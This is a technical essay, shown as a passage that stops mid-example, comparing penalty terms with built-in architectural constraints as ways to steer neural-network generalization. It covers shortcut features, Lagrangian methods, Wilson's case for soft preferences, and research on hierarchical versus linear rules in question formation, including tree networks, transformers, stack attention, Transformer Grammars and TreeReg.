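# Choosing which solution a neural network learns: auxiliary losses compared with architectural constraints

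## Why training data leaves the choice open, and two ways to make it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the function's outputs match the known answers in a set of examples. People then use the network on inputs that were not in the set. Many different functions can match the same examples, so the data alone doesn't determine which one training produces. Designers can influence the outcome in two main ways. They can build the network so that it cannot express the functions they don't want, or they can add a term to the training objective that penalizes those functions.

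*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) illustrates the problem with a shopper who wants to predict from a mango's colour and softness whether it is good, based on mangoes they have already tried. Suppose every good one so far was brown and soft, and every bad one green and hard. The rules "soft mangoes are good" and "brown mangoes are good" both fit this record perfectly, as does a list of the good mangoes already eaten that labels everything else "bad". The first two rules disagree about a soft green mango, and nothing in the record can decide between them.

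*Inductive Bias*, a set of lecture slides from Brigham Young University, gives an example with three yes-or-no features and labels for four of the eight possible inputs. Each of the other four inputs could be labelled "yes" or "no", so 2⁴ = 16 rules agree with all the data. For any one unlabelled input, eight of these rules give "yes" and eight give "no".

*Training-equivalent solutions* are rules that score equally well on the training data but differ on other inputs. The *intended generalization* is the one whose behaviour on new inputs the designers want. A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the right answer in training but isn't the intended basis for it. For example, a shopper who wants soft mangoes might learn to choose them by colour, which would fail if next season's mangoes came from a variety that stays green. Those mangoes would be *out-of-distribution*, meaning they differ systematically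 from the training data.

A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever leads it to one of these solutions rather than another, apart from the data. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the standard definition in 1980, which *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) quotes: "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", other than consistency with the training examples. Every learner has an inductive bias, even if its designers never thought about it. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) lists its sources in a neural network: the architecture, any built-in symmetries, the optimizer, the scale of the starting weights and the rule for when to stop training.

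The usual safeguard is to test the network on examples held back from training. This test would expose a memorized list of mangoes but not the colour rule, because the held-back mangoes come from the same stall. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records several times, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which fixes the starting weights. The resulting models did equally well on held-back data, but in every application they performed differently on stress tests, which probe behaviour that the ordinary test misses.

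### A penalty or a smaller set of functions

Write θ for the weights and L(θ) for the training loss, the measure of how badly the outputs miss the known answers. The soft method minimizes

L(θ) + λR(θ),

where R(θ) is zero for solutions of the wanted kind and positive for the rest. R is a *soft auxiliary loss*, also known as a penalty or regularizer, and the number λ is the *penalty weight*. The hard method minimizes L(θ) alone, but over a restricted set of functions, the ones with R = 0. When the network's structure imposes the restriction, it is a *hard architectural constraint*: no setting of the weights produces a function outside the set.

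Two features suffice for a worked example. Let x₁ be the intended feature and x₂ the shortcut, let both equal the target y throughout training, and let the model output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Any weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. Now add a little *weight decay*, a routine penalty μ(w₁² + w₂²) that favours small weights, and an extra penalty λw₂² on the shortcut. Among the exact fits, the cheapest has

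w₂/w₁ = μ/(μ + λ).

With μ = 0.01 and λ = 0.09 the ratio is one tenth, and the weights are about 0.91 and 0.09. If x₂ later reverses its sign, the output falls to about 0.82y. Without the extra penalty the weights are equal, the two features cancel, and the output is 0. With x₂ removed from the network, w₁ is 1 and the output stays at y. (If training may trade a little fit for smaller weights, both weights shrink by about 1% and their ratio stays the same.)

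The penalty works easily in this version because the model loses no accuracy by giving up the shortcut. Suppose instead that x₁ carries noise of variance 0.25 while x₂ remains a perfect copy of y, with y of variance 1 and μ set to zero. The shortcut, x₂, is now the better predictor, so the penalty has to outweigh a gain in accuracy. The best weights satisfy w₂/w₁ = 0.25/λ.

| Treatment of x₂ | Exact x₁: output when x₂ reverses | Noisy x₁: average output when x₂ reverses | Noisy x₁: mean squared error in training |
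|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | −y | 0 |
| λ = 0.09 | 0.82y | −0.44y | 0.02 |
| λ = 2.5 | 0.99y | 0.67y | 0.17 |
| x₂ removed | y | 0.80y | 0.20 |

On the noisy problem, the weight of 0.09 that nearly solved the clean one gives the wrong sign. Removing x₂ still works, but it leaves a training error of 0.20 that the shortcut would have avoided. Strictly speaking, then, the two rules are no longer training-equivalent. D'Amour and colleagues therefore distinguish underspecification, where the good and bad rules fit the training data equally well, from *structural* failure, where the bad rule fits better. Their example of structural failure is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink reflected a doctor's judgment, which may have used information missing from the photograph, so the most accurate classifier for that dataset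 had to use the ink.

### The hard method as a limit of the soft one

As λ grows, the soft method turns into the hard one, provided that the optimization is exact. The argument is short. Let θ* be the best weights in the restricted set, so that R(θ*) = 0, and let θ_λ be the weights that minimize the penalized loss. By definition θ_λ does at least as well as θ* on that loss:

L(θ_λ) + λR(θ_λ) ≤ L(θ*).

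Since L is never negative, R(θ_λ) is at most L(θ*)/λ, which shrinks to zero as λ increases. L(θ_λ) also never exceeds L(θ*). Under mild conditions (continuous functions and weights that stay bounded), the penalized solution therefore approaches the constrained one.

The argument holds if the designers want R to be zero. If they want R to be at most ε, a fixed penalty on R itself may miss that target whatever the value of λ. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give the example of minimizing cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, which has the solution x = arcsin ε. Minimizing cos x + c·sin x instead gives π/2 for every c below 1 and 0 for every c above 1, so no c gives a value in between. Penalties applied only to the excess over ε avoid this problem, as Ramirez et al. acknowledge.

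Their preferred remedy is a *Lagrangian* method, in which the penalty weight rises during training while the requirement is unmet and falls when it is met with room to spare. They tried fixed weights and the Lagrangian method on a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to reach 70%. None of 20 fixed weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, hit the target, though a finer search might have found one that did. The Lagrangian method hit it for 15 of 20 step sizes. At the target, it reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest.

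Real training also departs from the limit partly because it takes a finite number of steps. In the clean two-feature problem with μ = 0, any positive λ, however small, makes w₂ = 0 the unique optimum. But gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights downhill on the loss, gets there slowly when λ is small. With learning rate η, it needs about 1/(ηλ) steps to cut w₂ by a factor of 2.7, which is 10,000 steps for λ = 0.001 and η = 0.1. The loss is close to zero all that time, so an engineer who stops when the loss curve looks flat keeps much of the shortcut. If λ is huge, the learning rate has to stay below roughly 1/λ or the updates to w₂ overshoot and diverge, and at such a small learning rate everything else trains slowly.

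Some penalties also depend on inputs, and training evaluates these only on the inputs it samples. *Tree-Preconditioned Differentiable Optimization and Axioms as Layers* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that networks can learn to satisfy such a penalty on the training points while breaking the underlying rule elsewhere.

Finally, a network may lower the penalty without giving up the shortcut. Suppose the shortcut passes through two weights in a row, so that it contributes a·w₂·x₂ to the output, and the penalty is still λw₂². Halving w₂ and doubling a leaves the function unchanged and cuts the penalty to a quarter. Repeating this drives the penalty towards zero with the shortcut intact. Weight decay on a would penalise its growth, but the designers have to notice that it is needed. Deleting x₂ avoids the problem because the network then has no access to the shortcut, whatever its weights.

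### Where the bias sits, and whether it excludes

Whether a bias sits in the architecture or in the loss is a separate question from whether it excludes solutions or only disfavours them. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) comes close to equating architecture with hard limits and losses with soft ones when it says that the architecture determines which functions are available and the optimizer determines which of them is learned. That is a fair first approximation, but architecture also affects which of the available functions is learned. *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026) counts skip connections, which carry a signal past one or more layers, among the soft biases, alongside regularizers.

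| | Excludes solutions | Disfavours solutions |
|---|---|---|
| In the architecture | Delete the input x₂ | Divide x₂ by √10 before it enters the network |
| In the loss | Add a log-barrier, a term that rises to infinity as the size of w₂ approaches a set limit | Add λw₂² |

The top-right cell is an *architectural preference*. Dividing x₂ by √10 doesn't rule out any solution, since a larger weight can undo it. But weight decay penalizes larger weights more, and with μ = 0.01 the features contribute 0.91 and 0.09 to the output, exactly as they did with λ = 0.09. The same preference can therefore be built into either the loss or the architecture. It doesn't require weight decay, either. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) explains that gradient descent on a linear model with more weights than data points tends towards the exact fit with the smallest weights, and hence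 towards features with larger values. In the paper's polynomial-fitting demonstration, rescaling the terms is enough to shift the preference for low-degree ones.

Fewer people have used the method in the bottom-left cell, exclusion in the loss. *Constrained Deep Networks* (2019) reported that deep learning mostly avoided Lagrangian methods, despite their advantages, because the alternating updates could destabilize training. Plain penalties were easier to run. Ramirez and colleagues more recently measured the extra running time of a Lagrangian method at about 5% in one task and under 2% in another, although they grant that it can still oscillate or diverge. With exclusion in the loss, if the requirement depends on the data, meeting it on the training set does not guarantee meeting it on new examples. Deleting an input avoids this problem.

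### Wilson's case for preferences

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that designers should almost always choose preferences, the right-hand column, over restrictions. Wilson recommends starting with a model flexible enough to express any solution that could describe the data, then adding a preference for some solutions over others. On this view, restrictions are unnecessary and probably harmful, because they seldom hold exactly in reality. Riddle (1998) had already distinguished restriction biases from preference biases in lecture notes on decision trees, and called preference biases more desirable.

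Wilson's running example is a polynomial with many terms, Σ wⱼxʲ, and a penalty Σ γʲwⱼ² with γ > 1, which penalizes higher powers more heavily. If the data lie on a straight line, that line is the exact fit with the smallest penalty. If they don't, the model can still use the higher terms. Wilson fitted three problems of differing complexity with a second-order polynomial, an unpenalized fifteenth-order one and a penalized fifteenth-order one. The penalized model did at least as well as the other two at every training set size.

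The same recipe applies to a *convolutional network*, an image model that uses the same weights at every position, so that shifting the picture shifts the network's response. A soft version of this hard constraint would take an unrestricted network and penalize both the weights that a convolutional network lacks and the differences between weights that it would share. Wilson recommends a more practical construction, residual pathway priors, which Finzi and colleagues introduced in 2021. On molecules, whose properties do not change under rotation, a soft preference for rotational symmetry worked about as well as building the symmetry in. Where the data had only an approximate symmetry, or none, the soft version did much better. Even a built-in symmetry may hold only approximately. Gruver and colleagues found in 2023 that trained vision transformers, which have no built-in shift symmetry, can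 come closer to it than convolutional networks do, because sampling artifacts inside the convolutional networks break the symmetry.

There is a theorem behind the case as well. Fix a prior weight P(h) for every possible rule h before seeing the data. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, for errors measured between 0 and 1 on n independent examples,

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

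The bound depends on the prior weight of the rule that training found, not on the number of available rules. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a rule of prior weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰ has a true error at most 6 percentage points above its training error. At 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ the margin is 19 points. A large space of rules therefore need not hurt generalization if training finds one with a high prior weight. Wilson assigns high prior weight to rules with short descriptions and cites evidence that both large networks and real-world data tend towards such rules.

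Sterkenburg and colleagues object to that last step. The length of a rule's description depends on the language used, and a rule that is simple in one language can be complicated in another. They know of no theorem that links good generalization to the simplicity of an individual rule, as classical theory links it to the limited flexibility of a whole class of rules. Bounds like the one above are tight only when the rules that fit the data also happen to have high probability under the chosen prior. That is an assumption about the world, and they think calling it "simplicity" makes it look like a principle of method.

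The theorem is limited in a more basic way for choosing between training-equivalent solutions, because it concerns only new examples from the same source as the training data. In the clean two-feature problem, the rule that uses x₁ and the rule that uses x₂ both have zero error on that source, and the bound holds for both. The theorem supports the claim that a flexible model need not overfit, but it doesn't show whether a given preference picks out the intended rule.

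The evidence on symmetry needs the same care. A soft preference for symmetry gives way when the data contradict it, which is useful if the designer was only guessing that the symmetry holds. In the noisy two-feature problem, the data also contradict the preference, but the designer wants the preference to hold. The choice between a penalty and a constraint therefore depends on whether the data or the preference should prevail when they conflict. Ramirez and colleagues make a similar distinction, using penalties for preferences and constraints for non-negotiable requirements.

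Two other disputes bear on Wilson's case. The linguists Rawski and Heinz doubt that the hard–soft distinction is meaningful for learners, since every learner has some fixed set of computable hypotheses. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) concedes the point but replies that in large networks the limits of that set matter less than the preferences within it. That seems right for networks that can fit almost anything, but it has little bearing on a network from which an engineer has deliberately removed an input. Wilson also points out that the field has moved from networks specialized for one kind of data to using transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, for all kinds. Wilson attributes this to a bias towards short descriptions that neural networks and real-world data share. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) defends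 specialization even for language, but admits that matching an architecture to a dataset is still largely trial and error.

### Auxiliary losses that leave the optimum where it was

The penalties above work by changing which weights are best. An auxiliary loss can also help without changing the best weights, by changing how training approaches them. *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning* (Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella, 2026) isolates this effect in a setting simple enough to solve.

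In this set-up, a fixed "teacher" network produces the labels, with some random noise, and a "student" network with the same number of hidden units learns from a stream of fresh inputs. Both networks have two outputs that share the hidden units, one for the main task and one for an auxiliary task. The training loss is the main loss plus λ times the auxiliary loss. Because one teacher generates both sets of labels, its weights are optimal for both tasks and for every weighted sum of their losses, so changing λ does not move the optimum. But with noisy labels and a constant learning rate, the student keeps fluctuating around the optimum, and the size of the fluctuations determines its remaining error.

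For linear networks with fixed output weights of equal size for the two tasks, and a small learning rate, the error on the main task relative to training without the auxiliary task is

1 − ρ²λ(1 − λ)/(1 + λ),

where ρ is the correlation between the two tasks' output weights. The best penalty weight is √2 − 1, about 0.41, whatever the correlation, as long as it isn't zero. The gain is about 17% when the tasks coincide and 4% when ρ is 0.5. It vanishes at λ = 1, and beyond that the auxiliary task does harm. The case of identical tasks shows why. The second label averages out some of the noise, cutting its variance to 59% at the best λ, but the extra loss also makes each step 1.41 times as large, which increases the jitter. The product is 0.83. If the auxiliary labels have half the noise (in standard deviation) of the main ones, the best weight rises to 1.24, and if they have twice the noise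 it falls to 0.12. Nonlinear networks follow a similar pattern, though the best weight then varies with the tasks.

The auxiliary task also made training more likely to reach the predicted error. Milanesio and colleagues paired 30 random teachers with 30 random starting points for the student and numerically integrated the equations that describe training. Of the 900 runs, 457 reached the predicted error without the auxiliary task and 825 with it. In 374 cases only the version with the auxiliary task succeeded, and in 6 only the version without it. They call this analysis preliminary, and the failed runs got stuck in worse solutions rather than finding a rival rule that fit equally well. Still, the result makes steering experiments harder to interpret, because when a network trained with an auxiliary loss generalizes better, the loss may have penalized the wrong rule or only made the right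 one easier to reach. We can't tell which from the final score alone.

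## Turning statements into questions: networks built on parse trees

English yes-or-no questions provide a small, well-studied case of training-equivalent solutions. To turn "my yak does giggle" into a question, a speaker moves the auxiliary verb "does" to the front. Two rules fit this example. The *hierarchical rule* moves the auxiliary of the main clause, so it depends on how the words group into phrases. The *linear rule* moves whichever auxiliary comes first. They disagree when a relative clause separates the subject from its verb:

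- Statement: "your zebras that don't dance do chuckle"
- Hierarchical rule: "do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?"
- Linear rule: "don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?"

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear questions like this one and yet all learn the hierarchical rule, so humans must have an inborn bias towards it. Other linguists dispute how rare the evidence is. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, tested a version of the argument on neural networks. They generated sentences from a simple grammar with a 75-word vocabulary. A marker at the end of each input showed whether the network should copy the statement or turn it into a question. Statements with a relative clause on the subject appeared only among the copying examples, so both rules fitted all 100,000 training examples. The networks were then tested on turning statements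 of that kind into questions.

Because most networks made unrelated mistakes, such as confusing similar words, the main score was the share of questions that began with the right word. Nearly all the wrong answers began with the first auxiliary, so a score near zero meant the network had learned the linear rule.

The second task was to change a sentence from past to present tense. "My zebra by the yaks swam" should become "my zebra by the yaks swims", because the subject is "zebra". A linear rule that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun gives "swim". Again, both rules fitted the training data. This task served as a check, since a network with a general bias towards hierarchy should follow the hierarchical rule in both tasks.

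McCoy and colleagues first tried networks that read and write one word at a time, using an encoder to turn the input into vectors (lists of numbers) and a decoder to produce the output from them. They combined three types of recurrent unit, which updates the network's memory after each word, with three settings for *attention*, which lets the decoder look back at individual input words. Two of the nine combinations mostly followed the hierarchical rule on questions, with median scores of 78% and 64% over 100 random starts. None scored above 4% on tense.

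Details with no obvious link to grammar made a large difference to the scores. With the same kind of attention, a GRU scored 78% on questions and an LSTM 5%, although engineers often treat these two recurrent units as interchangeable. The GRU seems to have done better partly because it keeps its internal values within fixed bounds. An LSTM modified to do the same scored 43%. One design's score ranged from 17% to 90% depending only on the random seed.

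### Computing along a parse tree

A *parse tree* records how the words of a sentence group together. In "my yak does giggle", "my" joins "yak", "does" joins "giggle", and the two phrases join to make the sentence. A tree-structured encoder starts with a vector for each word and works up the tree, merging the vectors of each pair of sister nodes into one vector for their phrase, until a single vector represents the whole sentence. A tree-structured decoder works down the tree, splitting the top vector in two, splitting the results again, and producing a word at the end of each branch.

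This might favour the hierarchical rule because "does" in the yak sentence and "do" in the zebra sentence have the same position in the tree. Each is the first word of the phrase that joins the subject, although "does" is the third word of its sentence and "do" is the sixth. A network that learns to move the word in that position to the front can apply the same operation however long the subject is. The other auxiliary, "don't", is deeper in the tree, inside the subject.

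With correct parses for both encoder and decoder, the tree-structured network scored 99% on questions and 94% on tense. It was the only network McCoy and colleagues tested that followed the hierarchical rule on both tasks. It also got 69% of the test questions right in full, while every other network scored close to zero on that measure.

The tree network had the advantage of both its structure and the information in the parses. McCoy and colleagues separated the two with two controls. They gave an ordinary GRU the same parses, written as brackets in its input and output text, and they gave the tree network uniformly right-branching trees, in which each word joins everything to its right.

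| Network | Questions: correct first word | Tense: correct main verb |
|---|---|---|
| Word by word, no parse | 1% | 4% |
| Word by word, parse marked with brackets | 35% | 0% |
| Tree-structured, right-branching trees | 5% | 7% |
| Tree-structured, correct parses | 99% | 94% |

The network had to compute along the correct parse tree; neither the brackets nor the tree structure was enough alone.

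The tree network also needed trees in both its encoder and its decoder. With a tree-structured encoder and an ordinary decoder, it scored only 13% on questions. With an ordinary encoder and a tree-structured decoder, it got the first word right 90% of the time but produced no exactly correct outputs even on ordinary test sentences, mostly because it confused words of the same type. The decoder's tree is a considerable hint, because the relative clause keeps all three of its words ("that don't dance") in the correct question but would keep only two under the linear rule. The network's success shows that structure can steer generalization, but the designers had to supply much of that structure for every sentence.

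The tree network can still learn the linear rule. When McCoy and colleagues retrained it on data that unambiguously followed the linear rules, it reached 100% accuracy on questions and 99% on tense. The tree fixes the order in which the network combines words, but it only creates a preference between the two rules, which clear evidence in the data can override.

### Longer training, a different loss and different data

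Transformers soon replaced recurrent networks in most language work. They rely on attention throughout, so each position draws directly on others. Petty and Frank (2021), in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, gave transformers the same two tasks and found an even stronger preference for the linear rule. The median score on questions over ten runs was 0.03%. The transformers also followed linear rules for tense, where to insert "not", and which noun "himself" refers to.

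Petty and Frank used *early stopping*, which ends training when performance on held-back examples of the familiar kind stops improving. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) argue in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* that this ended training too soon. They trained transformers for 300,000 steps, continuing long after accuracy on familiar sentences had levelled off. Average accuracy on the separating sentences rose from under 40% to roughly 90% on questions, and from under 50% to roughly 80% on tense. They call this *structural grokking*, after the delayed generalization seen in small arithmetic tasks.

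Held-back examples could not have shown that further training would help, because both rules get them right. Among networks with 2 to 10 layers, those of medium depth succeeded most often, while the shallowest and deepest rarely or never did. Murty and colleagues also measured how closely a tree-structured computation could approximate what each transformer did internally. The approximation was closest for transformers of the most successful depth. The size of the weights did not predict which depths would work.

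Training length was not the only difference between the two studies. Petty and Frank's transformers learned only to produce the output, while those of Murty and colleagues learned to predict every word, including the words of the input statement. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, isolated this factor. For a statement s₁ … s₁₁ followed by a question s₁₂ … s₂₁, the language-modelling loss is

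−Σᵢ₌₁²¹ log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁).

The terms from 12 to 21 are the loss on the question. The terms from 1 to 11 amount to an auxiliary loss with a penalty weight of 1, but this auxiliary loss does not use trees or penalize the linear rule.

Ahuja and colleagues compared five training objectives on five tasks, with five runs each. Only language modelling led to hierarchical behaviour on all five tasks. It averaged about 75% on questions and on tense. The closest comparison is a transformer of the same type trained with the loss on the output alone. Its best average on English questions was 60%, even after a search over depth, width and the number of attention heads. On German questions and on turning active sentences into passive ones, some versions of the output-only transformer did as well as the language model, so the extra loss terms were not always necessary.

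The extra loss terms also helped a GRU, which followed the hierarchical rule on questions when trained as a language model but not when trained on the output alone. The failure of ordinary recurrent networks in 2020 was therefore partly due to the loss. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that the linear rule may be the simpler way to choose an auxiliary, but that phrase structure is the simpler way to account for whole sentences. They support this with a Bayesian comparison of grammars for a related agreement task, which weighs each grammar's fit to the sentences against its complexity.

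Networks that came to follow the hierarchical rule didn't necessarily lose the linear one. Ahuja and colleagues took a transformer that scored 30% partway through training and looked for attention heads to switch off, leaving all the weights unchanged. Switching off one set of heads left a subnetwork that scored 100% on the separating sentences, and switching off another left one that scored 0%. Subnetworks for both rules remained detectable through most of training, even as the full network's behaviour became more hierarchical. When the training data included 10,000 examples that only the hierarchical rule fitted, they searched extensively and found no linear subnetwork. A network with a high test score on ambiguous data may therefore still contain a competing rule in its weights.

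The statements that a network learns to copy also affect which rule it learns for forming questions. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, varied only these statements, kept the question examples ambiguous, and trained 50 transformers on each version. No run learned the hierarchical rule when none of the copied statements had a relative clause between subject and verb, but most runs did when all of them had one. Predicting such statements word by word requires the network to keep track of which verb belongs to which noun, even though copying them doesn't show which auxiliary to move.

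When the training data mixed the two kinds of statement, every run reached perfect accuracy on familiar sentences, but accuracy on the separating sentences often swung up and down during training. The runs that settled ended near 0% or 100%, depending on the seed. With fewer than five distinct sentence structures among the copied statements, the networks applied the hierarchical rule only to structures they had seen. They were unstable with between five and 50 structures, and reliably learned the rule in general with at least 50.

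A network can also acquire a preference for hierarchical rules from pretraining, before it is trained on the task. In *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, Mueller and Linzen (2023) took transformers pretrained on ordinary text and fine-tuned them on ambiguous examples of question formation and passivization. Adding layers strengthened hierarchical generalization more than adding width did. Pretraining on child-directed speech produced the preference with about a tenth as much text as pretraining on web pages or Wikipedia.

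These results weaken the 2020 conclusion that a consistent hierarchical bias requires explicit trees, but they don't make the trees redundant. The tree network reached 99% and 94% with early stopping, while the transformers needed much longer training and suitable data, and their success depended partly on the random seed.

### Networks that find their own structure

One compromise is a network that must use a tree but learns which one to use. McCoy and colleagues had tried a recurrent network of this kind, the ON-LSTM, whose memory updates follow a nested order, and it scored 5% on each task.

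Ginn (2024) tested a transformer version in *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency*. At each layer, a Tree Transformer estimates how likely each pair of neighbouring words is to belong to the same phrase, then reduces attention between words that probably belong to different phrases. The estimates can only rise from one layer to the next, so phrases grow until they cover the sentence.

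Both networks were trained on ambiguous examples to detect subject-verb agreement errors. On sentences where the rules gave different answers, the Tree Transformer scored 66.1 and a standard transformer 67.4, out of a perfect 100. When both were first pre-trained on ordinary text, the Tree Transformer scored higher, at 66.7 compared with 65.5. The largest gain was about three points, for pre-trained networks on very deeply nested sentences.

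The pre-trained Tree Transformer mostly inferred different trees from the ones a linguist would draw. It usually joined "the" to a following noun, as expected, but it joined "the" to an adjective before joining the adjective to its noun. It treated a relative clause as a unit in only about 5% of cases. Its estimates of the probability that two neighbouring words belonged to the same phrase were close to 50% for every pair in the first layer, 75% in the second and 87.5% in the third, so it hardly distinguished phrases. From the fourth layer on, it worked much like a standard transformer. Although the architecture made trees available, training did little to favour useful ones.

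Ginn's comparison may be unfair to both designs. With 2,400 training sentences, batches of 192 and at most 100 passes through the data, each network received at most about 1,300 updates. Murty and colleagues' plain transformers needed far more before their behaviour changed. Detecting errors is a classification task, and Ahuja and colleagues found that transformers trained to classify sentences often failed to generalize hierarchically.

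A more successful design gives the network a *stack*, a store in which the last item added is the first removed. Parsing programs use stacks to keep track of unfinished phrases. A parser reading the zebra sentence can put "your zebras" on the stack, put the relative clause on top, and remove the clause once it is complete, so that the subject "your zebras" is on top again when the parser reaches "do".

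In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) replaced the attention mechanism in one or two layers of a transformer with a trainable stack. The network receives no parses, so it has to learn what to add to the stack and what to remove. At each word it computes a weight for every possible action, and the stack combines the results of all the actions in proportion to their weights. Suppose the weights in the simpler version of the stack are 0.7 for adding a new vector, 0.2 for doing nothing and 0.1 for removing the top item. The new top is then 70% the new vector, 20% the old top and 10% the item beneath it. Because the result changes smoothly with the weights, gradient descent can train the whole network.

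In the second version, the *nondeterministic* stack, the weights also apply to combinations of an internal state and the symbol on top of the stack. The stack then sums over all possible sequences of actions. A partly read sentence can have several possible parses, and this design lets the network track them all with different weights.

DuSell and Cotterell trained five networks of each design, with early stopping. Each network had about 200,000 parameters and learned from 100,000 examples. In English, the transformer with one nondeterministic stack layer produced the complete correct question 32% of the time on average, compared with 0.5% for the plain transformer. Earlier work typically reported 0%, except for the tree network of McCoy and colleagues, which reached 69% but depended on correct parses.

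The 32% figure had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across runs. On the first word alone, the advantage over the plain transformer was small (73% to 65%). The plain transformer had also learned to predict every word of the statement, which may explain why it did so much better than Petty and Frank's. A second stack layer raised the first-word score to 86% but lowered the share of questions that were entirely correct to 19%.

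The stack did not produce the same preference on tense. In a version of the task where every verb uses "do" or "does", the transformer with one nondeterministic stack followed the hierarchical rule in 42% of its outputs and the linear rule in 52%, an improvement on the plain transformer's 15% and 85%. On the original tense task the stack didn't help, and about 94% of the outputs still followed the linear rule. By the two-task standard of McCoy and colleagues, stack attention does not give a general hierarchical bias, even though it helps considerably with questions.

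DuSell and Cotterell also report that weight decay, the routine penalty on large weights, generally made hierarchical generalization weaker.

### What a wrong tree costs

A designer who has parses can use them in the loss, as the TreeReg penalty does, or can make the network's computation follow them. The second option depends more on the parses being right, and *Transformer Grammars* (Sartran, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) measured how much more.

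A Transformer Grammar reads and predicts a sentence as a sequence of words and labelled brackets that mark its phrases. When a phrase closes, the network summarizes it in a single vector. A mask, which is a hard architectural constraint, then blocks later positions from attending to the words inside the phrase. In "the blue bird sings", the position of "sings" can attend to the summary of "the blue bird" but not directly to "bird".

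Sartran and colleagues compared the constrained network with a transformer of the same size that received the same bracketed text but had no mask, and with one that received only the words. They trained each design from 100 random starts. On 31 sets of grammar tests, the constrained network averaged 82.5%, the unmasked network 80.2% and the words-only network 69.5%. Most of the gain over the words-only network came from including the parses in the training text, and the constraint added 2.3 points.

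Even with the right trees, the constrained network was worse at predicting the next word, especially in whole documents. *Perplexity* measures a model's uncertainty about the next word, roughly as the number of equally likely options, so lower is better. For single sentences, the constrained network's perplexity was less than 2% higher than the unmasked network's. For whole documents, it was 19% higher, and worse than that of the words-only network. The constrained network had access to earlier sentences only as summaries, and it was worse at predicting words that had already appeared in those sentences.

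For the ablation, Sartran and colleagues kept the words in place and changed the trees. They made every tree branch to the left, made every tree branch to the right, or reversed the order of the branches, then trained new networks on each version. The table shows validation perplexities for two collections of news text, the Penn Treebank (about 1 million words) and BLLIP (about 40 million).

| Trees in the training text | Penn Treebank: constrained | Penn Treebank: unmasked | BLLIP sentences: constrained | BLLIP sentences: unmasked |
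|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 76.1 | 74.9 | 31.5 | 30.9 |
| Left-branching | 134.0 | 101.0 | 45.4 | 34.3 |
| Right-branching | 91.2 | 97.4 | 34.2 | 33.6 |
| Reversed | 239.7 | 129.3 | 49.3 | 38.5 |
| None (words only) | – | 77.3 | – | 32.2 |

Reversed trees roughly tripled the constrained network's perplexity on the Penn Treebank, while the unmasked network's rose by 73%. On BLLIP, perplexity rose by 57% for the constrained network and 25% for the unmasked one. Left-branching trees also harmed the constrained network much more. The unmasked network could learn to ignore a misleading bracket when it predicted words, though it still had to use data and capacity to predict the brackets. The constrained network could not ignore them, because they determined which words it could use.

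With wrong trees, both designs scored lower on the grammar tests than the network given no trees. The constrained network fell to between 52% and 57%, and the unmasked one to between 53% and 64%.

Right-branching trees are a partial exception. On the Penn Treebank they hurt the constrained network less than the unmasked one, and on BLLIP both networks' perplexities rose by about 9%. In a right-branching tree nearly all the phrases close at the end of the sentence, so the mask hides very little while the network is still predicting words.

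## Turning statements into questions: a penalty that rewards tree structure

Transformer Grammars have to follow the parser's trees, even wrong ones. A penalty can use the same trees without binding the model to them as strictly. *Sneaking Syntax into Transformer Language Models with Tree Regularization* (Nandi, Manning and Murty, 2025) introduced one called TreeReg, which adds a term to the training loss without changing the transformer's structure. This term falls when the network's internal vectors group words into the phrases that a parser found. The parser is needed only during training. The finished model is an ordinary transformer with no extra weights, and it processes plain text at the usual speed.

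### How TreeReg scores a phrase

In a network that processes a parse tree from the bottom up, the vector for a phrase depends only on the words inside it. A transformer that computes in a tree-like way should therefore represent a phrase more or less independently of the words around it, and TreeReg rewards this independence.

Each attention head in a layer produces a vector at every word. Nandi and colleagues pick a few heads in one layer and join their vectors end to end. The result, hⱼ, represents the text up to and including word j. For two such vectors of length 1, let d(x, y) be the length of the part of x that lies at right angles to y. It is 0 when the vectors are parallel and 1 when they are perpendicular. The independence score of the phrase from word i to word j is

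SCIN(i, j) = d(hⱼ, hᵢ₋₁) + d(hⱼ₊₁, hⱼ).

The first term compares the end of the phrase with the text just before the phrase, and the second compares the word just after the phrase with the phrase's end. A term is zero if the phrase has no neighbouring word on that side.

The loss then treats each phrase in the parse as a multiple-choice question about where the phrase divides. Splitting it after word q earns the score s(q) = SCIN(i, q) + SCIN(q+1, j). If the parser's split comes after word p, the loss for the phrase is

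log Σ_q exp s(q) − s(p),

which is small when the parser's split scores well above the others. Adding up these losses over all the phrases in a sentence gives L_TR, and training minimizes L_LM + αL_TR, where L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next word. The penalty weight α can generally stay at 1, according to Nandi and colleagues, because both terms are losses of the same kind.

Their example is "he is very happy now", with the words numbered 1 to 5. The phrase "is very happy" can split in two ways:

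- "is" + "very happy", with score SCIN(2, 2) + SCIN(3, 4)
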